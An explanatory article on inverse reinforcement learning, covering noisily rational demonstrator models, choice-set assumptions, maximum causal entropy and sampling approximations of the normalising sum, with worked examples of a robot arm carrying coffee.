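# Noisily rational demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning: choice sets and reward inference

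## Noisy rationality, trajectories and choice sets

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and an algorithm finds the highest-scoring behaviour by trial and error. This suits chess, because the rules already fix the score (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but few everyday tasks have such a rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives two examples from earlier work, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which a reward function is hard to write. In IRL, a person performs the task instead, and a program searches for a reward function that would make the person's behaviour sensible. Rawat and Rust trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew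 Ng and Stuart Russell.

A simpler rival method, behaviour cloning, copies the expert's behaviour outright. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares it with inverse reinforcement learning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A cloned policy may turn right at a certain junction because the expert did, but it has little information about what to do at a junction the expert never visited. A system that has inferred that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that don't appear in the demonstrations. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality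 by 16 to 24%.

### Trajectories and rewards

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. The demonstrator is the person who acts, and the learner is the system that infers the demonstrator's reward. A demonstration is a trajectory that the demonstrator produced for the learner to see.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person who steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. Each pass of picking up, carrying and putting down the cup is one trajectory. Because the arm has many joints and the joystick is awkward, a beginner or a user with a physical disability may only manage to stop the cup from turning over completely, while an expert can keep it level.

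A reward function assigns a number to each trajectory. Most work in the field, theirs included, builds that number from features:

r_θ(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for a trajectory. Φ(ξ) is a list of its features, which are measurable properties such as the share of the coffee spilled or the time taken, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The designer supplies the features, and the learner must find the weights. If the spilled share is the only feature, a weight of −1 describes someone who wants the coffee kept in the cup, and a weight of +1 describes someone who wants it poured out. The weights cannot capture a preference that none of the features measures, however many demonstrations the learner receives.

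Even with good features, the behaviour does not determine the weights. Gammelli and colleagues point out that if all the weights are zero, every trajectory is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Several less trivial rewards will usually fit too. One response is to add a criterion that selects a single reward. A Bayesian learner instead keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability, which requires knowing how likely the observed behaviour would be under each one.

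### Why a demonstration is noisy evidence

If the learner assumed that every demonstration was exactly optimal, it would treat an accidental jolt of the joystick as a deliberate choice, and two slightly different demonstrations of the same task would often contradict each other. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economics, where it is called statistical degeneracy. A model in which everyone takes the single best action in each state cannot explain why people in what looks like the same state act differently.

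Economists suppose that people respond to things the observer cannot see, so an optimal choice can look random to the observer. Researchers who work on robots more often attribute the randomness to the person, who makes small mistakes or settles for a nearly optimal option. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, mention robot operators of unequal proficiency and the human raters whose judgements supervise language models. Both accounts have much the same implication for the learner, which should treat demonstrations as evidence about the reward but expect some of them to be misleading.

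### The model and the update

The usual model treats the demonstrator as noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. They choose one trajectory from a set C, and better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

P(ξ | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(ξ)) / Z_θ(C)

Z_θ(C) = Σ exp(β r_θ(ξ′)), summed over every trajectory ξ′ in C

The left-hand side of the first line is the probability that a demonstrator with reward weights θ, choosing from C, produces the trajectory ξ. On the right, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. This exponential form has several separate justifications. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly reward governs the choice. At β = 0 all trajectories in the set are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. Z_θ(C) is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of everything in the choice set, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

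Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from the trajectory to the reward:

P(θ | ξ, C) ∝ P(ξ | θ, C) · P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to each reward before any demonstrations. P(θ | ξ, C) is the posterior, the probability it assigns afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner computes the right-hand side for every candidate reward and rescales the results to sum to one. For several demonstrations, it multiplies their likelihoods, assuming the demonstrations are independent given the reward. With N demonstrations, the product therefore includes the likelihood's normalising sum N times, and any error in that sum is repeated each time.

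The choice set appears in this calculation only inside Z_θ(C). Because Z depends on θ, it differs from one candidate reward to the next and does not cancel in the rescaling. A demonstration therefore supports a reward when it scores well under that reward compared with the alternatives in C. Its absolute score is irrelevant, since adding ten to the reward of every trajectory multiplies the numerator and each term of Z by the same factor and leaves the probability unchanged. Even with the right formula, β and features, a learner cannot interpret a demonstration without some view of what else the demonstrator might have done.

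### Explicit and implicit choice sets

When a researcher shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better, the choice set is {ξ₁, ξ₂}, and the learner knows it because the researcher chose it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call such a set explicit. In a demonstration the options are implicit. Nobody lists them, and the demonstrator may never have considered each one. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated. The learner does not observe this set and has to assume it.

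The distinction belongs to a wider framework in which they treat many kinds of human behaviour as a "reward-rational choice". Each such choice has a set of options and a grounding function, which translates each option into a trajectory (or a probability distribution over trajectories) so that the learner can compute its reward. For example, a person who can switch a robot off has two options, pressing the button or doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the trajectory in which the robot stops and stays still from then on, and doing nothing corresponds to whatever the robot was about to do. The learner can then interpret a button press as a preference for the first trajectory over the second, and the formula above applies. For demonstrations the grounding function is trivial, since each option is already a trajectory, so the difficulty lies entirely in specifying the set of options.

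Implicit choice sets are worth the difficulty because they can carry far more information than explicit ones. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal past a rug. If a person compares a path that crosses the rug with one that avoids it, and both end at the goal, the answer reveals something about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the rug-avoiding path reveals something about both, because the person could also have walked somewhere else and did not. The extra information comes entirely from trajectories that nobody performed, so it is only as good as the assumption that the person could have performed them. Jeon and colleagues call an implicit set "risky" for this reason.

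### Four sets that are easy to confuse

"What else the demonstrator might have done" can mean several things, and in the coffee example they come apart.

The largest choice set contains every trajectory the environment permits, which here means every motion the arm's joints and the laws of physics allow. According to Jonnavittula and Losey, existing methods commonly assume that the demonstrator chose from this entire set.

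A smaller set contains only the trajectories that this particular demonstrator can produce. Keeping a cup level is physically possible, and an expert can do it, but a user who lacks the motor control or the practice with the joystick cannot.

Reward inference also depends on which options the demonstrator considers. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who could buy either of two packets of peanuts but notices only the one with flashy packaging, a higher price and fewer peanuts, and buys it. An observer who assumes that the shopper considered both packets will infer a preference for all three features. In their subtler example, people asked to demonstrate a task with a "goal" may think only of trajectories that end there, since in ordinary speech a goal is where one stops. The learner treats the goal as one feature among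 several, so it interprets a trajectory that never reaches the goal as an option the person rejected.

The true choice set, C_H, contains the trajectories that the demonstrator was able to produce and actually considered. Jonnavittula and Losey define theirs by capability alone, which is enough for the coffee example. The assumed choice set, C_R, is the learner's guess at C_H. The demonstrator picks a trajectory according to P(ξ | θ, C_H), while the learner updates with P(θ | ξ, C_R), and the two sets need not agree. Freedman and colleagues add that C_R is distinct from the robot's own action space. Even if a robot arm could hold the cup perfectly level under its own control, its user may not be able to steer it that way.

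The "feasible reward set" in recent papers is a set of reward functions, not a set of options open to the demonstrator, as the name might suggest. Kim and colleagues use the term for all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal, or falls short of optimal by no more than a stated amount. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. They measure the shortfall against the best behaviour the environment permits, so a demonstrator's physical limits count as suboptimality in their framework, whereas in the model above they make the choice set smaller.

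### The coffee example in numbers

Jonnavittula and Losey suppose that the user cannot spill less than 75% of the coffee, and that the learner starts out undecided between two opposite rewards. As a numerical example, suppose the possible trajectories differ only in whether they spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the cup. The reward "upright" is minus the spilled fraction, the reward "spill" is plus the spilled fraction, and each has a prior probability of one half. With β = 5, a value that Jonnavittula and Losey use in another calculation about the same user, each trajectory is exp(5 × 0.25) ≈ 3.5 times as likely as the next worse one.

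The environment permits all five trajectories. The demonstrator can produce two of them, 75% and 100%, and considers both, so C_H = {75%, 100%}. They show the learner the 75% trajectory. If the learner knows the true choice set, it needs four exponentials:

| | "Upright" | "Spill" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% spilled | exp(−3.75) = 0.0235 | exp(3.75) = 42.5 |
| 100% spilled | exp(−5) = 0.0067 | exp(5) = 148.4 |
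| Normalising sum Z | 0.0303 | 190.9 |
| Probability of showing 75% | 0.0235 / 0.0303 = 0.78 | 42.5 / 190.9 = 0.22 |

Because the priors are equal they cancel, and the posterior for "upright" is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22) = 0.78.

In the top row, before normalising, the 75% trajectory scores about 1,800 times higher under "spill" than under "upright", because it spills most of the coffee. Dividing by Z reverses the result, because a demonstrator who wanted to spill had a better option and would have chosen it nearly four times in five. "Spill" keeps a probability of 22% because a noisy demonstrator who wanted to spill would still sometimes show the 75% trajectory. A second identical demonstration raises the posterior for "upright" to 0.92. With a single demonstration, it would be only 0.56 at β = 1 and would exceed 0.99 at β = 20.

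β describes a person who could have done better and sometimes fails to. The demonstrator who spilled the coffee did the best they could, and the formula can represent that only through the choice set. Treating the spill as noise and explaining it with a low β would therefore be a mistake. A learner that assumed all five trajectories were available to the demonstrator would favour "spill" at every β above zero.

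## How the model turns rewards into choice probabilities

Many rules would make better trajectories more likely than worse ones. A learner could rank the trajectories and assign a fixed probability to each rank, or make probability proportional to some power of the reward. The arguments for using an exponential instead start from different assumptions, and none shows that people choose according to that rule.

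### Where the exponential comes from

The choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959 holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If someone carrying coffee picks the 75% spill three and a half times as often as the 100% spill when five trajectories are available, the ratio should still be three and a half when only those two remain. If no option has probability zero, the axiom implies that each option has a positive weight of its own, and that its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights in the choice set.

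Luce's axiom doesn't specify how an option's weight depends on its reward. The form of the weight follows from one more assumption, that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If f(r) is the weight of an option with reward r, then f(r + c) / f(r) must be the same for every r, and the only increasing functions with this property have the form A · exp(βr) with β above zero. The constant A cancels when each weight is divided by the total. The economists' account, in which the randomness comes from what the observer can't see, gives the same formula if each option's unseen value is drawn independently from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Luce's axiom is least plausible when some options are near-copies of each other, as trajectories often are.

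Ziebart and colleagues arrived at the exponential in 2008 without a theory of how people choose. They asked what a learner should predict if all it knows is the average features of the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why those averages matter. When reward is a weighted sum of features, any behaviour with the same average features as the demonstrator's earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. Many probability distributions over trajectories share those averages, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one. (Entropy here measures the spread of predictions over trajectories. The entropy of the posterior, by contrast, measures the learner's uncertainty about the reward.) The problem is then:

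maximise −Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ)

subject to Σ p(ξ) Φ(ξ) = Φ̄ and Σ p(ξ) = 1

where Φ̄ is the average feature list of the demonstrations. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, θ to the first and λ to the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(ξ) to zero. This gives −log p(ξ) − 1 + θ · Φ(ξ) + λ = 0, and therefore

p(ξ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Z

The multipliers on the features turn out to play the role of reward weights, with β absorbed into them.

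The sums run over a list of trajectories, which the learner needs before it can apply the principle. Suppose the user of the robot arm gives many demonstrations and spills 80% of the cup on average. If the list contains only the 75% and 100% trajectories, the distribution must put probability 0.8 on the first. This requires a weight of about −5.5 on spilled coffee, so the learner infers that the user dislikes spilling. If the list contains all five trajectories from 0% to 100%, the most spread-out distribution averages 50%. Raising that average to 80% requires a weight of about +2.9, so the learner infers from the same demonstrations that the user likes spilling.

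The argument also assumes that the features cover everything the demonstrator cares about, and that a finite number of demonstrations gives an accurate average. Gleave and Toyer mention the formal defence that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises expected prediction error (measured by log loss) if an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data. This is a worst-case guarantee about predicting trajectories, and it doesn't establish that θ represents what the person wants.

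Jeon and colleagues apply the same principle in an appendix, but their constraint describes the person. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues represent this by letting the demonstrator's average reward fall short of the best available reward by ε. The most spread-out distribution with that average is again the exponential one, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. As ε shrinks to zero, β grows without limit. When ε equals the loss from choosing at random, β is zero. A larger ε makes β negative, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse options.

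The conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent seems too strong. Simon's satisficer rejects any option below a threshold, whereas a constraint on average reward allows an occasional terrible choice if the person usually does well.

These arguments are about someone whose choices follow the reward of the task, but a person who knows that a learner is watching may also want to be understood. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, with 59 people who moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often, in three trials each, people took a path that helped rule out the other goals. The average was 1.82 for those who were showing and 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. In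 a second experiment, with coloured tiles that were either safe or dangerous, people who were showing took detours across the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the reward better from these trajectories, even though they were inefficient. The noisily rational model can therefore give a useful answer even when its assumption about the demonstrator's motives is wrong.

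### Whole trajectories or single actions

In the form used so far, the model assigns one probability to a whole pass of the robot arm. The alternative treats a demonstration as a series of decisions, one at each state along the way. Ramachandran and Amir took this approach in 2007, in the paper that introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In a common version, the probability of taking action a in state s is

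P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_θ(s, b)), summed over every action b in A(s)

A(s) is the set of actions available in state s. Q_θ(s, a) is the long-run value of action a, meaning the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The likelihood of the demonstration is the product of the probabilities of the demonstrated actions, and Bayes' rule applies as before.

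"Bayesian" means that the learner uses the likelihood to compute a posterior over rewards. Either form of the likelihood works, and the coffee calculation used the one over whole trajectories. Maximum-entropy methods select a single reward instead, according to *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Keeping a full posterior takes a lot of computation. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning only in fairly simple environments, while methods that return one reward had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movement.

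The two forms represent the choice set differently. In the trajectory form, it is a list of trajectories, so a learner that assumes the user cannot keep the cup level can delete the trajectories in which the cup stays level. In the action form, the learner specifies which actions are available in each state and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Together, these determine which trajectories are available.

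This makes some limits awkward to express. "Cannot spill less than 75% of the cup" describes a whole pass, but the learner has to represent it as a missing joystick movement or as a movement that tilts the cup further than the user intends. Removing an action also removes every trajectory that passes through it. The transition model affects the long-run values too, since Q_θ assumes the best continuation that the model permits. A learner that wrongly believes the user could level the cup later will overrate the early movements that lead up to that point. If the user has false beliefs about how the arm responds, yet another set of values guided their choices.

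The two forms can make different predictions even when the environment is deterministic. Suppose the user first picks one of two grips. The first grip leaves one way to carry the cup, the second leaves nine, and all ten trajectories have the same reward. The trajectory model assigns each trajectory a probability of 0.1, so it predicts the second grip 90% of the time. The model that weights actions by long-run value predicts it 50% of the time, because the best continuation is equally good after either grip.

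### Outcomes that depend on chance

The disagreement is more serious when outcomes are random. A person chooses actions, but a trajectory also includes their outcomes. If the motors follow the joystick exactly, the user chooses the trajectory by choosing the movements. But if the cup slips in the gripper one time in ten, the user cannot choose a trajectory in which it doesn't slip.

Gammelli and colleagues note in their textbook that exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Z holds only in deterministic environments, where the state and action fix the next state. For random environments, they multiply the exponential by the probability of each transition along the trajectory. *X-MEN* (2022), a paper on inverse reinforcement learning with constraints, uses the same product and calls the exponential part the "choice probability". The difficulty is that this factor treats a lucky outcome as something the person can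 pick.

Take β = 1 and a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 10% and otherwise pays nothing. There are three possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Transition probability × exp(reward) | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure reward | 1 × exp(1) = 2.7 | 0.1% |
| Gamble and win | 0.1 × exp(10) = 2,202.6 | 99.8% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 | 0.04% |

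The model predicts that the demonstrator gambles about 99.9% of the time and wins 99.8% of the time, although nobody can win more than 10% of the time. Weighting each action by its expected value avoids this. Both actions are worth 1 on average, so each has a probability of 50%.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probability inside the exponential, where its logarithm is added to the reward. A one-in-ten chance lowers the reward by log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the model treats the win as an option worth 10 − 2.3 = 7.7 that the person can choose outright. The prediction gets worse as β rises and the demonstrator becomes more reliable. At β = 0.1, the same formula gives the gamble a probability of only 51%.

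Their example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, has two routes to a goal worth 1. The safe route always reaches it in two steps. The shortcut takes one step, but half the time it ends in a state worth −100 instead. If rewards lose enough of their value with each step of delay, the trajectory model favours the shortcut, although the safe route has the higher expected reward.

Trajectory weighting distorts the reward a learner infers. Suppose the learner is unsure whether the gamble's prize is worth 10 or 5 to the demonstrator, and it sees them take the sure reward once. With trajectory weighting, that choice is about 120 times as likely if the prize is worth 5 than if it is worth 10. With expected values, it is only about 1.2 times as likely. The learner that weights trajectories would be nearly certain, after one unremarkable choice, that the prize is worth only 5 to the demonstrator.

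### Maximum causal entropy

In 2010 Ziebart replaced the entropy of the whole trajectory with causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a trajectory splits into the randomness of the environment's transitions and the randomness of the person's actions in the states they reach. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this removes a "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment and makes each action depend only on what has happened so far.

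Even if the learner uses the true odds of winning, ordinary entropy adds a bonus of 0.33 to the gamble's score because the outcome is uncertain. This raises the predicted probability of choosing the gamble from 50% to 58%, while causal entropy leaves it at 50%.

The resulting model has the form of a recursion. With β = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected value of V(s′)

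V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for one step, and s′ is the state that follows. The learner starts at the last step, where no future value remains, and works backwards. Q averages over the possible next states, so a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. V is a "soft" maximum: it is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the others, and above it when several are similar. To fit the weights, the learner solves the recursion, compares the average features that the model predicts with those of the demonstrations, adjusts the weights to narrow the gap, and repeats.

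When the environment is deterministic, this model gives exactly the same probabilities as the trajectory model, as Gleave and Toyer and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) both point out. Causal entropy therefore also gives the grip with nine continuations a 90% probability. In the deterministic case, the normalising sum Z is exp(V) at the starting state, so the learner can compute it without listing trajectories.

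Whether that is a fault depends on what one believes about the demonstrator. In the causal-entropy model, people act as if they earned a bonus for keeping their options open, which is why they prefer the second grip. In the model of action values given earlier, people choose noisily now but evaluate each action as if they would never make another mistake. Neither model is obviously accurate for someone struggling with a joystick. Both handle chance correctly if the learner knows the transition probabilities. Several methods that Gleave and Toyer describe for larger problems do without a model of the environment by assuming that it is deterministic, so the difficulty with chance returns if it is not.

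### What β measures

Under the trajectory model, the odds between two options are exp(β × the difference in their rewards). At β = 5, a trajectory that spills 0.46 cups less than another is ten times as likely. At β = 1, the same odds would require a difference of 2.3 cups, which is more than the cup holds. As β grows without limit, each demonstration becomes a set of inequalities requiring the chosen trajectory's reward to be at least as high as that of every other trajectory in the choice set.

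β has units, because it multiplies the reward. If the designer measures spilled coffee in percentage points instead of fractions of a cup, 5 becomes 0.05 and every probability stays the same. More generally, doubling all the weights and halving β changes no prediction, so no quantity of demonstrations can separate the two. Only their product is identified.

Researchers get round this by fixing either β or the size of the weights. Maximum-entropy methods usually set β to 1, so the size of the weights also reflects how consistently the person chooses. In their grid experiments, Jeon and colleagues restrict the weight vector to length 1, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Suppose the demonstrations imply that β times the weights is −4 for spilled coffee and −3 for minutes taken. This vector has length 5 (the square root of 16 + 9), so under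 this convention β is 5 and the weights are −0.8 and −0.6. The ratio of the weights describes how the person trades coffee against time, and β describes how consistently they do so. A robot needs only the ratio to find the best trajectory, but it also needs β to predict what the person will do next.

Even with this convention, β depends on more than skill. If time were in seconds, the same behaviour would give a different length and a different β. The loss implied by a given β also depends on the choice set. At β = 5, a user who wants the cup upright but can produce only the 75% and 100% spills loses on average about 6% of a cup compared with the best they can do. With all five trajectories available, the average loss at the same β is about 10%. A value of β from one task or group of users may therefore not mean the same thing in another.

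Jeon and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong rationality parameter, though for a different decision. Their simulated person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off, and a separate parameter governed how rationally the person chose between the two. When the person chose at random but the learner treated the choice as evidence about the reward, the learner's beliefs moved far from the correct ones, and its expected regret relative to acting on the true reward was high. When the person was at least moderately rational, the error in the beliefs was small.

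### Which form researchers use now

Both forms appear in recent papers, sometimes in the same one. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study which feedback a teacher should give so that the learned reward still works in new environments. They score demonstrations action by action, using long-run values, and score comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by the reward of whole trajectories. Most of their analysis then takes β to its limit, where all four kinds of feedback become inequalities of the same type, so mixing the two forms matters little. Away from that limit, each form would need its own justification.

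The trajectory form is convenient in robotics because a planner often supplies complete motions. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) have a robot infer the purpose of a task from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes short programs that might describe what the person intended, and a planner helps score how rational the demonstration would be under each. The underlying model applies the exponential rule to the execution of a plan, with a parameter β_traj in the role of β. A motion is more likely when its cost is low, and its probability is zero if it is physically infeasible or violates the proposed goal. On new scenes, the system's success rate exceeded that of comparable planners without this inference by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and by 28 points after three. The comparison covers the whole system, so it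 doesn't show how much the choice rule contributed.

Their normalising sum is an average over the motions that the planner proposes and that pass the feasibility check. The assumed choice set therefore consists of motions the robot's planner can generate, whether or not the demonstrator could have produced or thought of them.

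## Sampled alternatives and similar trajectories

The normalising sum Z has one term for every trajectory in the choice set, and the learner must recompute it for every candidate reward. In the coffee example, the true choice set gave two terms per reward. An agent that makes 20 moves on a grid of 100 squares, with four directions available at each move, has about 1.1 trillion possible move sequences. The backward recursion from maximum causal entropy still handles them quickly, because trajectories that reach the same square at the same step share the same continuations. The learner evaluates those continuations once and reuses the result, so it computes about 8,000 action values (100 squares × 4 moves × 20 steps) instead of a trillion trajectory rewards. Ziebart and colleagues used this technique, called dynamic programming, to compute Z exactly in 2008.

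Dynamic programming is impractical for a robot arm. Dividing each joint's range into 20 angles gives a seven-joint arm 1.28 billion configurations, and allowing 20 speeds per joint squares that number. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dynamic programming also needs the transition probabilities, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, note that robots may handle objects whose physical properties are unknown. The approximations that Jeon and colleagues list in their survey either replace the reward near the demonstration with a simpler function or estimate Z from a sample of trajectories.

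Both approaches can change the choice set as well as the calculation. Dynamic programming sums over every trajectory that the transition model permits, so its choice set is definite, even if it is wrong for the demonstrator. An approximation may leave out some of these trajectories, which affects the inferred reward in the same way as assuming that the demonstrator never had those options.

### Approximating around the demonstration

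Levine and Koltun look only at trajectories close to the demonstration. They treat a trajectory as one long list of numbers, u, containing the actions at every step. Near the demonstration, they replace the total reward with a quadratic function that has the same height, slope and curvature there. The exponential of a downward-curving quadratic is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a known formula, so the learner gets Z without summing anything. With β = 1, this Laplace approximation is

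log P(u | θ) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

Here g is the list of slopes of the reward at the demonstration, H is the matrix of its curvatures, |−H| is the determinant of −H, and d is the number of entries in u. At a peak the curvatures are negative, so the first term is a penalty for any remaining slope. The second term is larger for sharper peaks. If u were a single number and the reward peaked exactly at the demonstration, the demonstration's probability density would be 0.40 with a curvature of −1 and 0.80 with a curvature of −4. If the curvature were −4 but the reward had a slope of 2 at the demonstration, the density would be only 0.48.

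The formula fails if a candidate reward puts the demonstration in a valley, because a bell curve can't be fitted there. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial term that turns every demonstration into a peak, and gradually reduce its weight to zero during fitting.

The local approximation ignores any other peaks. Suppose the arm can carry the cup past a laptop on the left or on the right, and the user goes left. Under one candidate reward, the best path on the right scores 2 points higher than the best path on the left, and the two peaks have the same shape. The full Z is then 1 + e² ≈ 8.4 times the sum over the left-hand paths alone. A learner that uses the full sum counts the demonstration as evidence against this reward, because the user passed up a better path, but a learner that uses the local approximation does not.

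Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. This driver adjusts each movement without comparing whole routes, so the trajectories near the demonstration may describe well what the driver considered. But if the user of the arm considered both sides of the laptop and chose the left, the same approximation discards the information in that choice.

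### Estimating the sum from a sample

Importance sampling can include distant trajectories, but only some of them. The learner draws M trajectories from a sampling distribution q, which gives each trajectory ξ a known probability q(ξ), and computes

Ẑ_θ = (1/M) Σ exp(β r_θ(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ), summed over the sampled trajectories ξ₁ to ξ_M

Dividing by q corrects for uneven sampling. If the sampler produces one trajectory ten times as often as another, each appearance of the more frequent one counts a tenth as much. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the full Z, provided that q gives every trajectory in the set some chance of appearing.

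*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) uses this idea to learn a reward without a model of the environment. Among the distributions over trajectories that approximately match the average features of the demonstrations, the method finds the one closest to a baseline distribution Q. The solution is the familiar exponential multiplied by Q(ξ). The transition probabilities appear in both Q and the sampling distribution, so they cancel in the ratio and the learner does not need to know them. On a grid of 2,500 squares, with ten demonstrations and ten sampled trajectories, the method recovered a reward similar to the expert's. A maximum-entropy method that first had to estimate the transition probabilities failed to learn the high reward at the goal.

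The baseline also works as a graded choice set. A trajectory that the baseline policy never produces has probability zero under every reward, and one that it rarely produces gets little weight. Like the trajectory model, the method also treats random outcomes as if the demonstrator could choose them, because Q includes the transition probabilities as a factor outside the exponential.

Importance sampling works badly if the sampler misses trajectories that contribute large terms to the sum. Suppose that, in the coffee example, a sampler draws the 75% and 100% spills with probability 0.485 each and the other three trajectories with probability 0.01 each. Under the reward "upright" with β = 5, the sum over all five trajectories is 1.40, and the trajectory that spills nothing accounts for most of it. A sample of ten has a 74% chance of containing only the two large spills, and the estimate is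 then about 0.03. If one of the ten spills nothing, the estimate jumps to about 10. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes this very high variance.

The estimate of 0.03 is far too low for the full sum. But the user in the example can produce only the 75% and 100% trajectories, and the sum over that true choice set is also 0.03, so the sampler's estimate happens to be right for this demonstrator.

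### Guided cost learning

The ideal sampling distribution is proportional to exp(β r_θ(ξ)). Every term in the estimate would then equal Z, and one trajectory would be enough. The learner can't sample from this distribution at first because it doesn't yet know the reward. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the reward together. Their robot runs its current controller, adds the resulting trajectories to a pool and updates the reward using the whole pool. It then adjusts the controller to do better under the new reward, and repeats. Since the pool comes from many versions of the controller, the learner divides each trajectory's exp(β r_θ(ξ)) by the average probability that those versions assign to it.

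Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a real robot that had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. Both methods represented the reward with a neural network. Guided cost learning placed the plate successfully in every attempt, while the older method never did. It poured successfully in 84.7% of attempts, compared with 10% for the older method. In simulation, giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution as the original ones.

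The learned reward was less reliable than the controller. When the researchers reused the reward from the pouring task to train a new controller for a different cup position, the success rate was 34%, compared with 84.7% when they learned the reward and controller together at the new position. They attribute the difference to the sampling distribution, which made the reward accurate only near the trajectories in the pool.

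With small batches, they also had to add the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. Fitting the reward means raising the demonstrations' scores relative to Ẑ, the estimate of Z. If the sample contains nothing similar to the demonstrations, the learner can raise their scores without limit while Ẑ stays the same. Adding the demonstrations to the sample prevents this because raising their scores then raises Ẑ too.

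Some earlier methods left out the division by q. Finn and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the right answer as the sample grows, and that it fails to recover good rewards. Without the division, the learner treats the sampled list as though it were the choice set, so the sampler's bias toward certain trajectories becomes an assumption about the demonstrator.

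### McFadden's correction for sampled alternatives

Economists had met the same problem with housing. A household choosing a home may have many thousands of options, too many for a researcher to collect data on them all. Daniel McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) showed that a researcher can estimate the household's preferences from a small sample of these alternatives. The result applies to the multinomial logit model, economists' name for the exponential choice rule.

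Let C be the full choice set, i the dwelling the household chose, and Vᵢ its value (β times the reward, in the notation used so far). The researcher uses some procedure to select a smaller set D that contains i. Let π(D | i) be the probability that the procedure selects D when the household has chosen i. McFadden's corrected probability is

P(i | D) = exp(Vᵢ + log π(D | i)) / Σ exp(Vⱼ + log π(D | j)), summed over every j in D

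This follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that the household chooses i and the researcher then selects D is π(D | i) · exp(Vᵢ) / Z(C). Dividing this by its sum over all the alternatives in D cancels Z(C), so the researcher never has to compute the full sum. The result requires "positive conditioning", which means the procedure must be able to select D whichever member of D the household had chosen.

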